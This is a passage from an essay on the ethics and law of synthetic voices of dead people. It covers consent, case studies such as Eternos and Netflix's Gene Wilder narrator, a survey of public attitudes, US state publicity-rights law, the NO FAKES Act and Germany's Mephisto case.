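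The satirist's purpose makes some difference. A sketch that mocks the pacifist is about him and his views, and the audience can disagree with it, whereas the recruiting video doesn't address pacifism and uses him only to attract attention. But if the army hired an impressionist to read the same script with the same caption, the result would still seem disrespectful, so at least part of the objection to the cloned voice applies to any imitation used this way.

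Accuracy is often the first thing people mention when they ask what cloning adds, but it matters mainly because it deceives people, and the caption has ruled that out. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes the technology as much more accurate than any human impersonator. Listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues confused clones with the original speakers far more often than they confused two people with similar voices. However, those people weren't trying to imitate anyone, and a professional impressionist would presumably do better.

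It matters more that a synthetic voice has no performer. When Sam Waterston reads Lincoln's letters, the audience hears a particular actor interpreting Lincoln, and can blame Waterston if he does it badly. Waterston can also turn down a script he finds shameful. Without voice cloning, the army would have to find an impressionist willing to do the pacifist's voice for a recruiting advertisement, and some would refuse. With an openly available cloning model on its own computer, the army can produce the voice without anyone else's cooperation.

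Cloning also uses the dead person's own recordings as material. An impressionist studies recordings too, but makes the sound with her own voice. The army computes the pacifist's timbre from speeches he gave against it. This is like cutting up someone's love letters to make a ransom note, which is nastier than parodying their style. Documentary editors also cut up recordings, usually without wronging anyone. The reuse becomes objectionable when it turns the recordings against the speaker's purpose in making them.

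ElevenLabs offers a library called Iconic Voices, which includes the voices of the dead actors Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier. Disclosure deals with only one of the three problems that Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, raises about the library in *ElevenLabs’ Latest Release Highlights the Issue of Digital Necromancy*. It addresses misrepresentation, but not the lack of consent or the appropriation of something as personal as a voice.

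A novelist may spend years on one book, which readers know to be the novelist's work. If the pacifist left forty hours of tape, software could produce more than that in a day, using scripts written by anyone. Ten years later, most of the recordings people find when they search for him might be synthetic. Even if every one of them were honestly labeled, the genuine speeches would still be hard to find, an effect no impressionist has ever been able to produce.

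### Who has a complaint

*The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* considers four possible victims of a simulation of a dead person: the deceased, the bot, the living and society. The recruiting video contains no bot that could plausibly object, and the example leaves out the family. Real cases, such as Qiao Renliang's, usually involve the family as well.

If Nagel, Feinberg and Pitcher are right, the pacifist himself has a complaint. If Partridge is right, he has suffered no harm, but the army has still broken a practice that living people depend on. A woman who speaks at peace rallies today can watch the video and learn that a recruiter may one day do the same to her. This leaves her worse off, even though nobody has deceived her, and she may stop letting people record her.

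The Epicurean argument is therefore not enough to defend the fourth premise. It shows at most that the dead man is not a victim, while the premise rules out every wrong except deception, whoever suffers it. A defender of the premise would have to agree with Taylor that no one can wrong the dead, and also explain away the complaints of living parents and pacifists.

Supporters of disclosure can take a more modest position that is easier to defend, which is that the video is wrong but should not be forbidden. A cruel joke at a funeral is also wrong, but nobody should go to prison for it. The pacifist's case supports only a restriction on using a voice for someone else's ends against what its owner stood for, not a general ban on making the dead say new things.

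Even that would be hard to apply to most people. The schoolteacher went to prison for his beliefs and then repeated them in public for forty years, so nobody has to guess what he would have refused. Few people leave a record like that, and many of those few change their minds.

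## Who can give permission for a dead person's voice

Anyone who wants to clone a dead person's voice and thinks a label isn't enough will probably look for permission, but few people leave instructions before they die. People who make these voices rely on one of four grounds: consent the person gave before death, a licence from the estate, a relative's judgement of what the person would have wanted, or possession of the recordings.

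### What each ground covers

Consent given before death is the only form of permission that comes from the speaker, and it covers only the uses the speaker had in mind. A grandmother who records her voice so that software can read new bedtime stories to her grandchildren has agreed to its use for words she never recorded, but not to its use in advertisements.

The rights that survive a person's death vary by country and, in the United States, by state. An estate can license the voice to a producer, often for money. The licence settles whether the estate will sue, but it doesn't show that the dead person would have agreed, and the rights may belong to a company or to a nephew who never met the person.

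A relative's judgement is about whether the dead person would have agreed, which is different from whether the relative agrees. Doctors make the same distinction when they ask an unconscious patient's family what the patient would want. A widow who runs her husband's estate can both grant a licence and judge whether he would have agreed, and the two are easy to confuse. Morgan Neville appealed to both over *Roadrunner*, citing the blessing of Bourdain's estate and a conversation with Bourdain's widow.

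Possession gives someone the means to clone a voice but no right to do it. A saved voicemail or a downloaded interview is enough.

Permission for one use may not extend to the next. The voice might say new words, serve a new purpose, run on a later model or pass to a new owner, and the four grounds differ on each:

| Ground | New words | New uses | Later models | Transfer to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
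| Own consent | Yes, if the person knew the system would generate them | Only uses the person agreed to | Only if the person agreed to changes | Only if the person agreed to it |
| Estate's licence | If the contract allows them | If the contract allows them | If the contract allows them | If the contract allows it |
| Relative's judgement | As far as the relative knows the person's views | Needs a fresh judgement | Needs a fresh judgement | No, because it depends on having known the person |
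| Possession | No | No | No | The recordings pass on, but no permission comes with them |

Later models matter because a company can feed the same recordings into a new system every year. If a griefbot uses the voice, a new language model may also change what the griefbot says.

### Michael Bommer

Michael Bommer's consent to an AI version of his voice was about as good as consent can be. Grieshaber and Hadero (2024) visited him at home near Berlin for *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives*, when he was 61 and had a few weeks to live. His wife, Anett, had told him she would miss being able to ask him questions, so he worked with a friend, Robert LoCascio, the head of Eternos, to build a voice that could answer them.

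Eternos has customers read out 300 phrases, such as "the door is open", and spends two days computing a voice from them. Customers can also answer questions about their lives and political views. The set-up costs $15,000. Bommer recorded extra sentences in German to capture different moods, but the voice still left out his "hmms" and pauses.

Bommer knew that the system would produce new sentences, and he tested it by pretending to be Anett and asking whether it remembered their first date. The voice replied that they had met online and that his feeling that she would suit him had been "100% confirmed". If that had been wrong, he could have corrected it. He has since died, and Lohmann (2024) reported in *Eternal life* that the AI could now speak in his place. Bommer agreed in general to whatever it says now, but he can no longer hear or correct it.

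Bommer's consent probably covers some later changes too, since he expected the voice to become more like his own and imagined his family one day meeting an avatar of him in a virtual room. But agreeing to a better likeness isn't quite the same as agreeing to let a different model generate what the voice says. Eternos combined its own model with language models from Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and companies like these replace their models often. If Anett opens the software in 2035, she may hear Bommer's voice speaking sentences generated by a model that was built after he died.

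LoCascio says the legal rights belong to the person who trained the AI and can pass to relatives like any other asset. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites a German report that Anett would own the voice and could delete it. Owning it wouldn't expand what the man who made it had agreed to. He made it for his family, so a company that wanted to use it in an advertisement would need some other justification.

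His consent does not oblige anyone to listen. Anett wasn't sure she would use his synthetic voice. She thought that, at least at first, she would rather sit on the sofa with a glass of wine and one of his old sweaters.

A person has less to consent to when the system is more limited. Shi and DiFranzo compare Bommer's voice with Dadbot, which James Vlahos built from about a dozen hour-long interviews with his dying father. Dadbot chose among replies that Vlahos had written and recordings he had edited. It was sometimes obvious when Dadbot had no suitable reply, whereas a language model can make up something plausible that the father never said.

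### Gene Wilder

Netflix's reality show *Wonka's The Golden Ticket*, which opened in September 2026, uses a synthetic version of Gene Wilder's voice as its narrator. Wilder died in 2016, and nobody has reported that he agreed to a synthetic voice. Boyd (2026) reports in *Why Wonka's The Golden Ticket recreated Gene Wilder's voice with AI* that his widow, Karen Wilder, gave permission on behalf of his estate, and that ElevenLabs worked with Netflix to recreate the voice. The narrator explains the rules and talks to the contestants throughout each episode, so the show needs lines that Wilder never recorded.

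Netflix told viewers more than most producers do. It announced the synthetic voice and the estate's permission with the trailer in June, according to Loving (2026) in *Netflix Recreates Gene Wilder's Voice With AI for 'Willy Wonka' Competition Series*. It also showed text early in the first episode stating that the voice "has been recreated with the consent of Mr. Wilder's estate". Eddy (2026) quotes this text in *‘Wonka’s The Golden Ticket’ Is Moronic* and adds that it "doesn't make it go down any easier". The text identifies who authorised the voice, which labels rarely do. It doesn't identify who wrote the lines, but few viewers will think Wilder did.

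The critics knew the voice was cloned, so their complaints show which objections can remain when disclosure works. Several were about consent. One X user wrote that Wilder "never agreed to have his voice cloned". The actor Jackson Rathbone rewrote the film's "Oompa Loompa" song as a warning to anyone who dies without signing a will, as Howard (2026) reports in *Netflix Facing Wonka Reality Show Backlash After Using AI*.

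Others objected to the result. *Variety*'s review called the show a "ghoulish misuse of AI" and complained that a computer can copy Wilder's tone but not his comic timing, according to LADbible's *Gene Wilder's family responds to backlash over his AI voice* (2026). A better model might fix the timing, but it wouldn't satisfy Ulanoff (2026), a self-described fan of AI who argues in *Soulless AI Gene Wilder voice is the worst example of AI slop* that it's time to stop bringing back the dead, especially for a reality show.

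Some people who knew Wilder defend the voice. Rusty Goffe, who played an Oompa Loompa in the 1971 film and came out of retirement for the show, found it "magical" and said he sometimes thought Wilder was on the set behind him. One fan wrote that Karen Wilder's approval was "good enough for me" because "He loved his wife."

That fan treats an estate's licence as a judgement about what Wilder wanted. Karen Wilder, who was married to him for 25 years, can judge that far better than anyone on X. But in her published statement she spoke of the joy people find in his performance and of introducing it to a new generation, and didn't claim that he would have agreed.

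There is weak evidence that Gene Wilder himself would have objected to this use of his voice. Ring (2026), in *Netflix's new Wonka show uses an AI Gene Wilder voice*, recalls a 2005 interview and reports that he thought Wonka remakes were "all about the money". He was talking about other people remaking the story, eleven years before he died, and had little reason to think about voice cloning. Still, if he objected to remakes on those grounds, he would probably have objected to a game show with a $3 million prize.

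### Relatives who object and relatives who agree

The people who made the clips of Qiao Renliang, a famous singer, had no claim to his voice or image beyond possessing pictures and recordings of him. In one clip, the avatar told fans and Qiao's parents that he was "not really gone" and was living peacefully elsewhere, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

His father, Qiao Kangqiang, heard about the videos from a relative. On 16 March 2024 he demanded that every AI video of his son be removed, Lu reports in *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger’s digital version of late son*. By the end of the month, a Weibo topic about his complaint had more than 240 million views, according to Asia News Network's *AI ‘resurrection’ of dead stars raises ethical, legal concerns*. Shine's *Growing controversy of reviving celebrities with AI* reports that the videos of Qiao came down,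 but similar ones of other dead stars were still easy to find.

The father said that the makers hadn't asked the family and that the videos rubbed salt in their wounds. He didn't say that his son would have refused. His complaint was about the living, and it would stand even if his son had loved the idea. It was unusually strong here because the avatar spoke to the parents directly. The parents still keep their son's memory public on their own terms, by posting videos of their own lives and promoting the skincare brand he founded.

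Relatives can also permit uses of a dead person's voice that go too far. CGTN describes a family in Shandong province who hired a technician, Zhang Zewei, after an 80-year-old woman's only son died in a car accident. She had a heart condition, and they were afraid that the news would kill her. Zhang played the son on video calls, using software to imitate the son's face and voice. The mother told him she missed him, and Zhang, speaking as her son, promised to come back and look after her.

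The family may well have been right that the son would have wanted to spare his mother. But she was as close a relative as he had, and they couldn't ask her permission without telling her he was dead. If the agreement of some relatives were enough, nobody could object to the calls. Many people did object when Zhang posted a video of the story in 2023, although others found it compassionate. His mother had died by then, and the family had agreed to the publication.

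The family gave full permission for the Shandong calls, and the complaint is that nobody told the mother. This is the reverse of the Qiao clip, where a label wouldn't have helped.

### What 93 services explain in public

Most companies that sell recreations of dead people publish little about whose permission they need. Shi and DiFranzo audited 93 services by reading material available without an account, such as terms, privacy policies, help pages and app-store listings. Of these, 53 commemorate or simulate dead people, 17 do the same for dead pets, and 23 are tools that can copy a living or dead person's voice, likeness or personality.

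One main coder judged the information about each of the 93 services. The researchers call information "thin" if it is missing, ambiguous, generic or dependent on the person making the request. Information was thin for 82 services on consent or authority, for 82 on how to object, and for 77 on deleting or exporting data. Only 34 services clearly labelled their output as synthetic. Another 32 relied on context, which may be enough for a mourner who ordered the voice but not for a cousin who receives the file.

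Fifty-three services took the uploader's word about the person being copied, and 12 left it unclear how they checked. Only 14 were designed mainly for people to record or create their own version before death. The most common basis for a recreation is therefore that the uploader has the material and makes a claim that nobody checks.

Some of the totals make the services look worse than they are. Of the 82 services that gave little information about objections, 52 had a general reporting process and 12 gave an email address, so only 18 had no visible way to object. Qiao's father could have sent a complaint to any of those 52, but he wouldn't have known what evidence to provide or who would decide. The total for consent is also high partly because the researchers counted services that said nothing about family disagreements. If only checks on the represented person are considered, 65 services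 gave little information.

Of the 53 services for dead people, 24 are static memorial pages, which don't hold conversations. All 24 counted as thin on consent, but so did 27 of the other 29, so the memorial pages don't explain the result. The result also holds across the full set of 93 services when the 20 about which the researchers had low confidence are excluded, since 64 of the remaining 73 were thin on consent.

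With only one coder, we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed, especially over a word as open to interpretation as "generic". The search was also mostly in English, so it provides little evidence about the Chinese market. Some companies may check permission carefully once a customer signs up. Shi and DiFranzo accept this, but reply that a relative without an account can't see those checks or rely on them when making a complaint.

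### Authority after the voice exists

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that asking for permission once, when someone creates the voice, isn't enough, because the model can later change, relatives can inherit the account, the company can close, or a private clip can become public. They use the term "relational authority" for the idea that several parties hold claims over a recreation and that these claims shift over time. They propose keeping the authority traceable, so that anyone affected can find out who permitted what.

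Under one proposal, each recreation would carry a record of who made it and on what basis. The record would distinguish what the person recorded from what a model generated, and it would stay with any clip that leaves the original app. People with a stake, including relatives whose messages went into the system, could demand a review. The company would have to accept the objection for review, preserve the disputed material and explain its decision. Pausing, exporting, transferring and deleting a recreation would be separate choices.

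For Bommer's voice, such a record could show that he supplied the phrases himself. It could also show when Anett took over and when Eternos switched to a new language model. In 2040, a grandchild who asked the voice about the family could then see how much of the answer came from Bommer.

The proposal is weaker against people who act in bad faith. The uploader supplies much of the record, and a false claim of permission looks like a true one unless somebody checks it. A clip can also lose the record as easily as any other metadata. When a fan runs an open model at home, no company keeps a record or receives complaints.

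It also leaves the hardest disputes unresolved. Shi and DiFranzo don't give every affected person a veto, because one objector could then destroy a memorial that comforts everyone else. That is reasonable for a shared photograph, but Qiao's father wanted the videos gone, and a decision to keep them, however well explained, would have done little to help him. Whoever reviews such a complaint still needs some idea of whose wishes count most.

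### What the public accepts

Americans seem to give the dead person's own wishes much more weight than the family's. In a survey experiment in August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends are considering a service that would use her texts, recordings and pictures to recreate her as a "virtual android". Participants rated how socially acceptable this was, first without knowing her wishes and then assuming her parents had agreed. Finally, each participant was randomly assigned to learn either that Catherine had agreed to the recreation while alive or that she had refused.

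| What participants knew | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 11% |
| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 27% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% |

The friends in this story would order the recreation themselves and know what it was, so nobody would be deceived. Yet only about one participant in nine found it acceptable when Catherine's wishes were unknown. Participants may have worried about the friends' mental health, but that wouldn't explain the gap between 58 and 3 per cent in the last two rows, where only Catherine's wishes differ. The gap is good evidence that most people don't believe the fourth premise, that misleading the audience is the only wrong at stake. They could be mistaken, but a defender of disclosure can't appeal to common sense.

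The parents' agreement helped much less than Catherine's own. Only 17 per cent of participants said they would agree in the parents' place, compared with 28 per cent who said they would agree to their own recreation if they were Catherine.

The experiment has limits. An android that copies someone's looks and way of thinking is more unsettling than a voice, and people might be more generous to a husband than to a group of friends. Everyone answered the question about acceptability several times, so some may have changed their answers because they could tell the researchers expected the new information to matter. The researchers excluded the 35 per cent who failed the comprehension questions. These limits are unlikely to account for a gap of 55 percentage points, but the exact figures for a parent's or an actor's voice could be quite different.

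Most people leave no instructions, and the same survey is relevant to what should happen in that case. An opt-out rule lets anyone recreate a dead person who didn't forbid it, while an opt-in rule requires the person to have agreed. Shi and DiFranzo cite an opt-out proposal from Harbinja and colleagues, who want an enforceable "do not bot me" clause.

People with mild preferences may never write them down, so an opt-out rule would allow some recreations that the person would have disliked, and an opt-in rule would prevent some that the person would have liked. In the survey, 59 per cent opposed their own recreation, about twice as many as favoured it. If that holds more widely, an opt-in rule would go against fewer people's wishes and spare the majority from having to refuse in writing.

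The drawback of an opt-in rule is that it excludes the many people who died too early to agree. It would have allowed Bommer's voice but ruled out Wilder's, regardless of what his widow thought.

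## Rights over a dead person's voice in the United States

Legal protection for a dead person's voice in the United States comes from the right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of one's name, voice and likeness. Congress hasn't passed a federal version, so each state decides whether the right survives death and for how long. The states that protect a dead person's voice mostly treat the right as property, so whoever inherits it can refuse to license the voice, sue people who use it without permission, or license it even if the dead person never consented.

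### How the right became inheritable

Bela Lugosi played Count Dracula in Universal's 1931 film and died in 1956. Universal later licensed his likeness in the role for toys, T-shirts and other goods, and his widow and son sued for the profits. In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), the California Supreme Court ruled against them by four votes to three. The majority held that the right to exploit a name and likeness was personal, so Lugosi could only use it during his lifetime. His family could have inherited a business selling Dracula T-shirts if he had started one, but he had not.

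Chief Justice Rose Bird dissented. She argued that fame, like other property people hope to leave to their families, is often the product of years of work, and she proposed protecting it for fifty years after death. California's legislature largely agreed with her. A statute in force since 1985, now section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, gave heirs control over the use of a dead person's voice or likeness in advertising and on merchandise. The term was originally fifty years; it is now seventy, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1836* (2024). In a similar dispute in Tennessee, a federal appeals court decided in 1980 that Elvis Presley's right of publicity had died with him, but the state legislature made such rights inheritable four years later.

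California's statute barely restricted films, plays, books and songs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* calls this the "expressive works" exemption. Heirs could stop a company from printing a dead actor's face on a mug, but they had no claim under the statute if a studio put him in a new film. The exemption mattered little while studios couldn't convincingly recreate dead actors.

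In January 2024 two podcast hosts released an hour-long comedy special in a synthetic version of the late comedian George Carlin's voice. It opened with a notice that this was an AI impersonation and not Carlin. His estate sued anyway, and the hosts settled and took the special down, so no court ruled on whether the notice made any difference. Before the settlement, a spokeswoman said that one of the hosts had written the script himself, so the notice, though accurate about the voice, was apparently misleading about who wrote the jokes.

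California closed the gap later that year with AB 1836, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. As introduced, the bill covered only replicas used in a way related to the work the person did while alive, as Right of Publicity Roadmap explains, but the final version has no such limit.

### Current rules in three states

California and New York regulate "digital replicas", the statutory term for realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, instead expanded the definition of a voice to include simulations. The table below compares their rules on synthetic voices of the dead. The California damages are from Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*, and the New York column is from Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*.

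| | California | Tennessee | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | Everyone | Professional actors, singers, dancers and musicians who lived in the state at death and met the same commercial-value test |
| How long | 70 years | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially | 40 years |
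| What requires the heirs' consent | Producing or distributing a replica in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording | Making a voice available to the public, knowing that the use is unauthorised | Using a replica in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance, knowing that it is an unauthorised replica |
| Damages | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | Actual damages and profits, with no minimum | $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus profits and possibly punitive damages |

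All three states also require consent for advertising and merchandise. For these uses, New York protects anyone who meets its residence and commercial-value tests. Tennessee goes further by allowing claims against companies that supply software whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Anyone who uses a voice unlawfully there may face a misdemeanour charge.

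The three laws have similar exceptions, and normally don't require consent for news, commentary, criticism, satire or parody, or for a use so brief that it hardly matters. Tennessee's exceptions are hard to rely on because they cover only uses that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech already protects, so a producer has to predict how a court would interpret the Constitution.

In California and Tennessee, disclosure can still decide whether a documentary needs consent. Both states let film-makers portray a dead person as themselves without consent, unless the film is intended to give, and does give, the false impression that it is an authentic recording in which the person took part. If Morgan Neville had released *Roadrunner* under these rules without the estate's consent, he could have lost the exception because the synthetic lines were unlabelled. A caption over each synthetic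 passage would probably have kept it. New York exempts documentaries without that condition, so the heirs would have no claim under its replica rule even if viewers were completely fooled.

Rights over a dead person's voice can depend on where the person lived. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962, but her executors maintained that she had been a New York resident, which reduced the estate's taxes. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that those claiming her publicity rights were bound by that position. At the time of her death, New York did not recognise publicity rights for dead people, so the claimants had no rights to enforce.

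### New York's disclaimer rule

New York's first law on dead performers, in force since May 2021, came close to making disclosure a complete safeguard. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) prints the old wording beside the new. Under the 2021 text, a producer who used a replica of a dead performer without consent was liable only if the use was likely to make the public think the heirs had authorised it. The producer could avoid liability by stating conspicuously, in the credits and in any related advertisement showing the replica, that nobody had authorised the use.

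If a studio in 2023 cast a dead Broadway actor as a detective in a new film over his daughter's objections, she had no claim under this rule as long as the credits and the trailer stated that the use was unauthorised. The fourth premise was in effect the law for this kind of film, because heirs had a claim only if someone misled the audience.

New York's disclaimer was unusual because it had to state that nobody had given permission but didn't have to mention AI. A European label has roughly the opposite requirements, since it must mention AI but doesn't have to say whether anyone gave permission. New York's rule therefore tested whether admitting the lack of permission could replace permission.

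The old law also applied only to replicas that played fictional characters in scripted audiovisual works or performed music live, so it did not cover ordinary audio recordings. Its definition of a replica excluded new recordings made up entirely of independently recorded sounds, even if those sounds imitated the person's voice. That exclusion was presumably meant for human impressionists, but a company selling a cloned voice could have tried to rely on it.

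Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 11 December 2025, and it took effect that day, according to the law firm MSK. It removed the deception test and the disclaimer exception, so the detective film would now need the daughter's consent, whatever appeared in its credits. The law now also covers sound recordings and no longer excludes imitated voices. A replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person, but a reasonable observer no longer has to take it for a real performance.

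Some of the changes help producers. Heirs now have to show that the user knew the replica was unauthorised, and the performer must have had commercial value, which the old replica rule didn't require. The legislature also kept a clause that limits liability to uses on products, merchandise, goods or services, or in selling them. A film-maker could argue that this clause excludes a replica in a drama, but a court would probably resist that reading because it would defeat much of the amendment's purpose.

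### Why New York changed its mind

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA lobbied for the change. In her letter to Hochul, *Support S.8391 (Gianaris)*, Damon (2025) called the deception test "compromise language" and complained that it "did not require consent from the family". She added that people can now make lifelike replicas on a smartphone. According to the bill's official justification, which also mentioned smartphones, the state had to protect dead people "from being exploited" (quoted in Golenbock's *Ground-breaking AI Legislation Affecting Advertising and Digital Rights*, 2025).

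Damon's letter objects that a film-maker could tell the truth and still use the performer without asking. It doesn't mention any viewer who missed or misunderstood a disclaimer. New York's experience therefore adds little to the evidence on the first three premises, but it counts against the fourth, because the legislature accepted that premise for a class of films and then abandoned it within five years.

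How much it counts is debatable, because the union had its own interest in the outcome. A digital replica of a dead star, used without anyone's permission, competes with living actors even if it is clearly labelled. BroadwayWorld's *NY Governor Kathy Hochul Signs Bills to Boost AI Transparency* (2025) reports that Tony Simone, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, praised progress in protecting "the rights of working actors". Protecting living actors is a legitimate aim, but it isn't a reason to think the dead are wronged.

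New York still relies on disclosure in other cases. On the same day, Hochul signed a law requiring advertisers to identify synthetic performers, as TheWrap's *NY Governor Signs AI Protection Bills Requiring Ad Transparency* reports. The law applies to invented people who aren't recognisable as any real performer, but it doesn't cover radio or other audio-only advertisements. Advertisers who break it face a fine of $1,000, or $5,000 for later offences. The two laws are reasonably consistent, since an invented person has no wishes or heirs and only the audience can be harmed.

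### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, which is still a bill, would create a national right over digital replicas of living and dead people. Legislators reintroduced it on 20 May 2026, the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (Donaldson, 2026). On 30 September its main Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it in the full Senate, but Ted Cruz alone blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes this as part of their long-running quarrel over how to regulate AI. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

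The committee's version, published by the U.S. Congress, rules out disclosure as a defence more explicitly than any of the three state laws. A defendant could not avoid liability by disclosing that the replica was unauthorised or that it was made with AI. New York's old rule and the European rules depend on these two disclosures.

But disclosure still matters for documentaries under the bill. Like the laws in California and Tennessee, it exempts historical and biographical portrayals unless they create the false impression of an authentic recording, and it doesn't require the film-maker to have intended this. A caption seems the obvious way to prevent that impression. The most likely reading is that a label can help show that a documentary qualifies for the exception, but can't protect a film that doesn't qualify for one.

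The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, to a maximum of seventy years, if they showed authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years. Having an old film or record on sale counts as use, so a film star's heirs could renew almost automatically. The family of someone who left only home videos would probably lose the right after ten years.

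The bill also covers people who died before it passes, but it sets extra conditions for those who have been dead for more than ten years. If it became law in 2027, Gene Wilder would fall into that group, and his estate would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show recent authorised use. The Netflix show would presumably count as that use.

When a rights holder sends a valid notice, a platform would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible and tell both the rights holder and the uploader, or lose its protection from liability. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the original's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. A simple fingerprint changes whenever someone trims or re-exports the audio. If the late union leader's family got a clip of his cloned voice taken down,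 a slightly shorter version might not match, and they would have to find it and send another notice.

An individual who posted an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company at least $25,000. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, even without proof of losses. Suppliers of cloning software would be liable only if their product was mainly designed or marketed for copying specific people without permission, or had little other commercial use. A general voice-cloning service would not normally be liable, even if some customers used it to copy dead people's voices.

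The Act could undo New York's reform. It would override state claims about replicas in expressive works, except claims that existed on 2 January 2025. California's rule took effect one day before that cut-off, but New York still had its disclaimer rule and did not replace it with a consent rule until December 2025. On a plain reading, the Act would therefore override the consent rule. A performer's heirs could use the new federal right instead, but it might lapse after ten years, whereas New York's lasts forty.

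### Free speech

A film with a synthetic actor is speech, so the First Amendment limits how much legislatures can restrict it. In the same week as *Lugosi*, the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by Rudolph Valentino's nephew over a fictionalised television film about him. Chief Justice Bird, who had wanted to make the right of publicity inheritable, wrote that the Constitution still protected the film. She thought heirs could control merchandise without also controlling the stories other people told about the dead.

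It is harder to decide whether the First Amendment protects a story about a dead person when the story uses a digital replica of them. In 2001 the California Supreme Court considered T-shirts with a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act whose members were all dead. It ruled that the First Amendment protects an artist who transforms a celebrity's likeness into something new, but not one who simply reproduces it for sale. An accurate voice clone seems to be a reproduction, but a producer who gives it a new script and a new role could plausibly argue that the work is transformative under this test.

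Whether consent rules survive a court challenge may depend on the fourth premise. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts often ask whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same purpose. If the purpose is to stop people from being fooled, a label is an obvious alternative and requiring consent looks excessive. But a label would not serve a law meant to stop others from taking over a dead performer's voice. Legislators who defend these laws mainly as protection against deception therefore weaken them. In her office's release *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Blackburn promotes the bill partly as a defence against "deceptive deepfakes".

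Critics also worry that heirs will use the laws to control how history is told. The exceptions address much of this concern, since a biographer, a satirist or a news programme generally needs no permission. Heirs have most control when a producer casts a dead performer as somebody else, as in the detective film, and vetoing that use doesn't stop anyone from criticising the performer.

The difficult cases are dramas based loosely on a real life. New York used to exempt these works whatever their degree of fictionalisation, but it now exempts those with "some degree" of it, which is also the wording in the NO FAKES Act. Nobody knows how much fictionalisation is too much to qualify. A cautious producer making a film about a dead singer's last year might pay the estate to avoid a legal dispute, and the estate could then ask for changes to the script.

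The takedown rules could also lead platforms to remove lawful parody, because leaving it online risks a lawsuit while removing it carries little risk. The bill penalises people who knowingly send false notices, with a minimum of $25,000 for each one. But a satirist who wants a video restored has to sign a statement in front of a notary, agree to be sued in federal court and wait at least 14 days, and the platform may still refuse. If the video is about an election, two weeks may be too long. Several senators raised First Amendment concerns before the committee vote but said they expected to resolve them before the full Senate voted, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

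### People whose voices had no market

California and New York grant rights over a dead person's voice only where there is commercial value, so most dead people are not covered. This condition goes back to *Lugosi*, in which the family wanted a share of the profits from T-shirts and candy dispensers. The requirement also limits the number of estates that film-makers have to find and ask for permission.

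The pacifist in the recruiting video would probably get no protection in either state, as under Bartholomew's proposal. His claim would fail in New York anyway because he left no family, and rights under New York law end when a person neither transfers them nor leaves heirs. A property right needs a living owner to enforce it, so the law does least for people who die with no one to take over the right.

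A person's voice can gain commercial value because of their death, so these rights might cover the victim of a notorious crime. The family would have to prove that value, perhaps by showing that companies want to use the voice. Parents who find the idea of selling their son's voice repellent would have to argue in court that it is worth money. In New York, they would also have to register their claim with the state before suing, and they couldn't sue over anything that happened before they registered.

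Tennessee's law and the federal bill drop the requirement. Senator Chris Coons, another sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, said in the release from Senator Blackburn's office that it should protect people "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington". Minimum damages matter to ordinary families at least as much as the right itself. If a neighbour posts a clone of a dead Tennessee bus driver's voice, the driver's widow can ask a court to stop him, but she may have no financial loss to recover. Under the federal bill she could claim at least $5,000, and the neighbour would have to pay her reasonable legal fees if she won.

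## Rights over a dead person's voice in other countries

In American law, a claim over a dead person's voice depends mostly on whether the voice is worth money and who inherited the rights to it. Judges and legislators elsewhere often start from the dignity of the dead or the feelings of their relatives, so a bus driver's family may have as good a claim as a film star's. Lawyers call protection of a person's voice, image, name or dignity after death a post-mortem personality right. Some countries barely recognize such rights. In others, whether labelling a voice as synthetic can defeat a claim depends largely on what the right protects.

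### Germany: dignity and money

In Germany, the right to develop one's personality freely ends at death, but the state's duty to protect human dignity continues. That protection weakens as people's memory of the dead person fades. The Federal Constitutional Court set out these rules in 1971 in a case about Klaus Mann's 1936 novel *Mephisto*, which follows an actor who builds a career under the Nazis. Readers recognised the actor as Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued to stop a West German edition, and the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the son in 1968. The Constitutional Court's judges split three to three, so the ban stood.

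The publisher's edition carried a notice, close to a disclosure, telling readers that the main character's actions and attitudes were largely Mann's invention, but the courts banned the book. This counts only partly against the fourth premise, because the judges also doubted that readers could tell the invented episodes from the real ones. Another publisher released the novel in 1981, and nobody stopped it.

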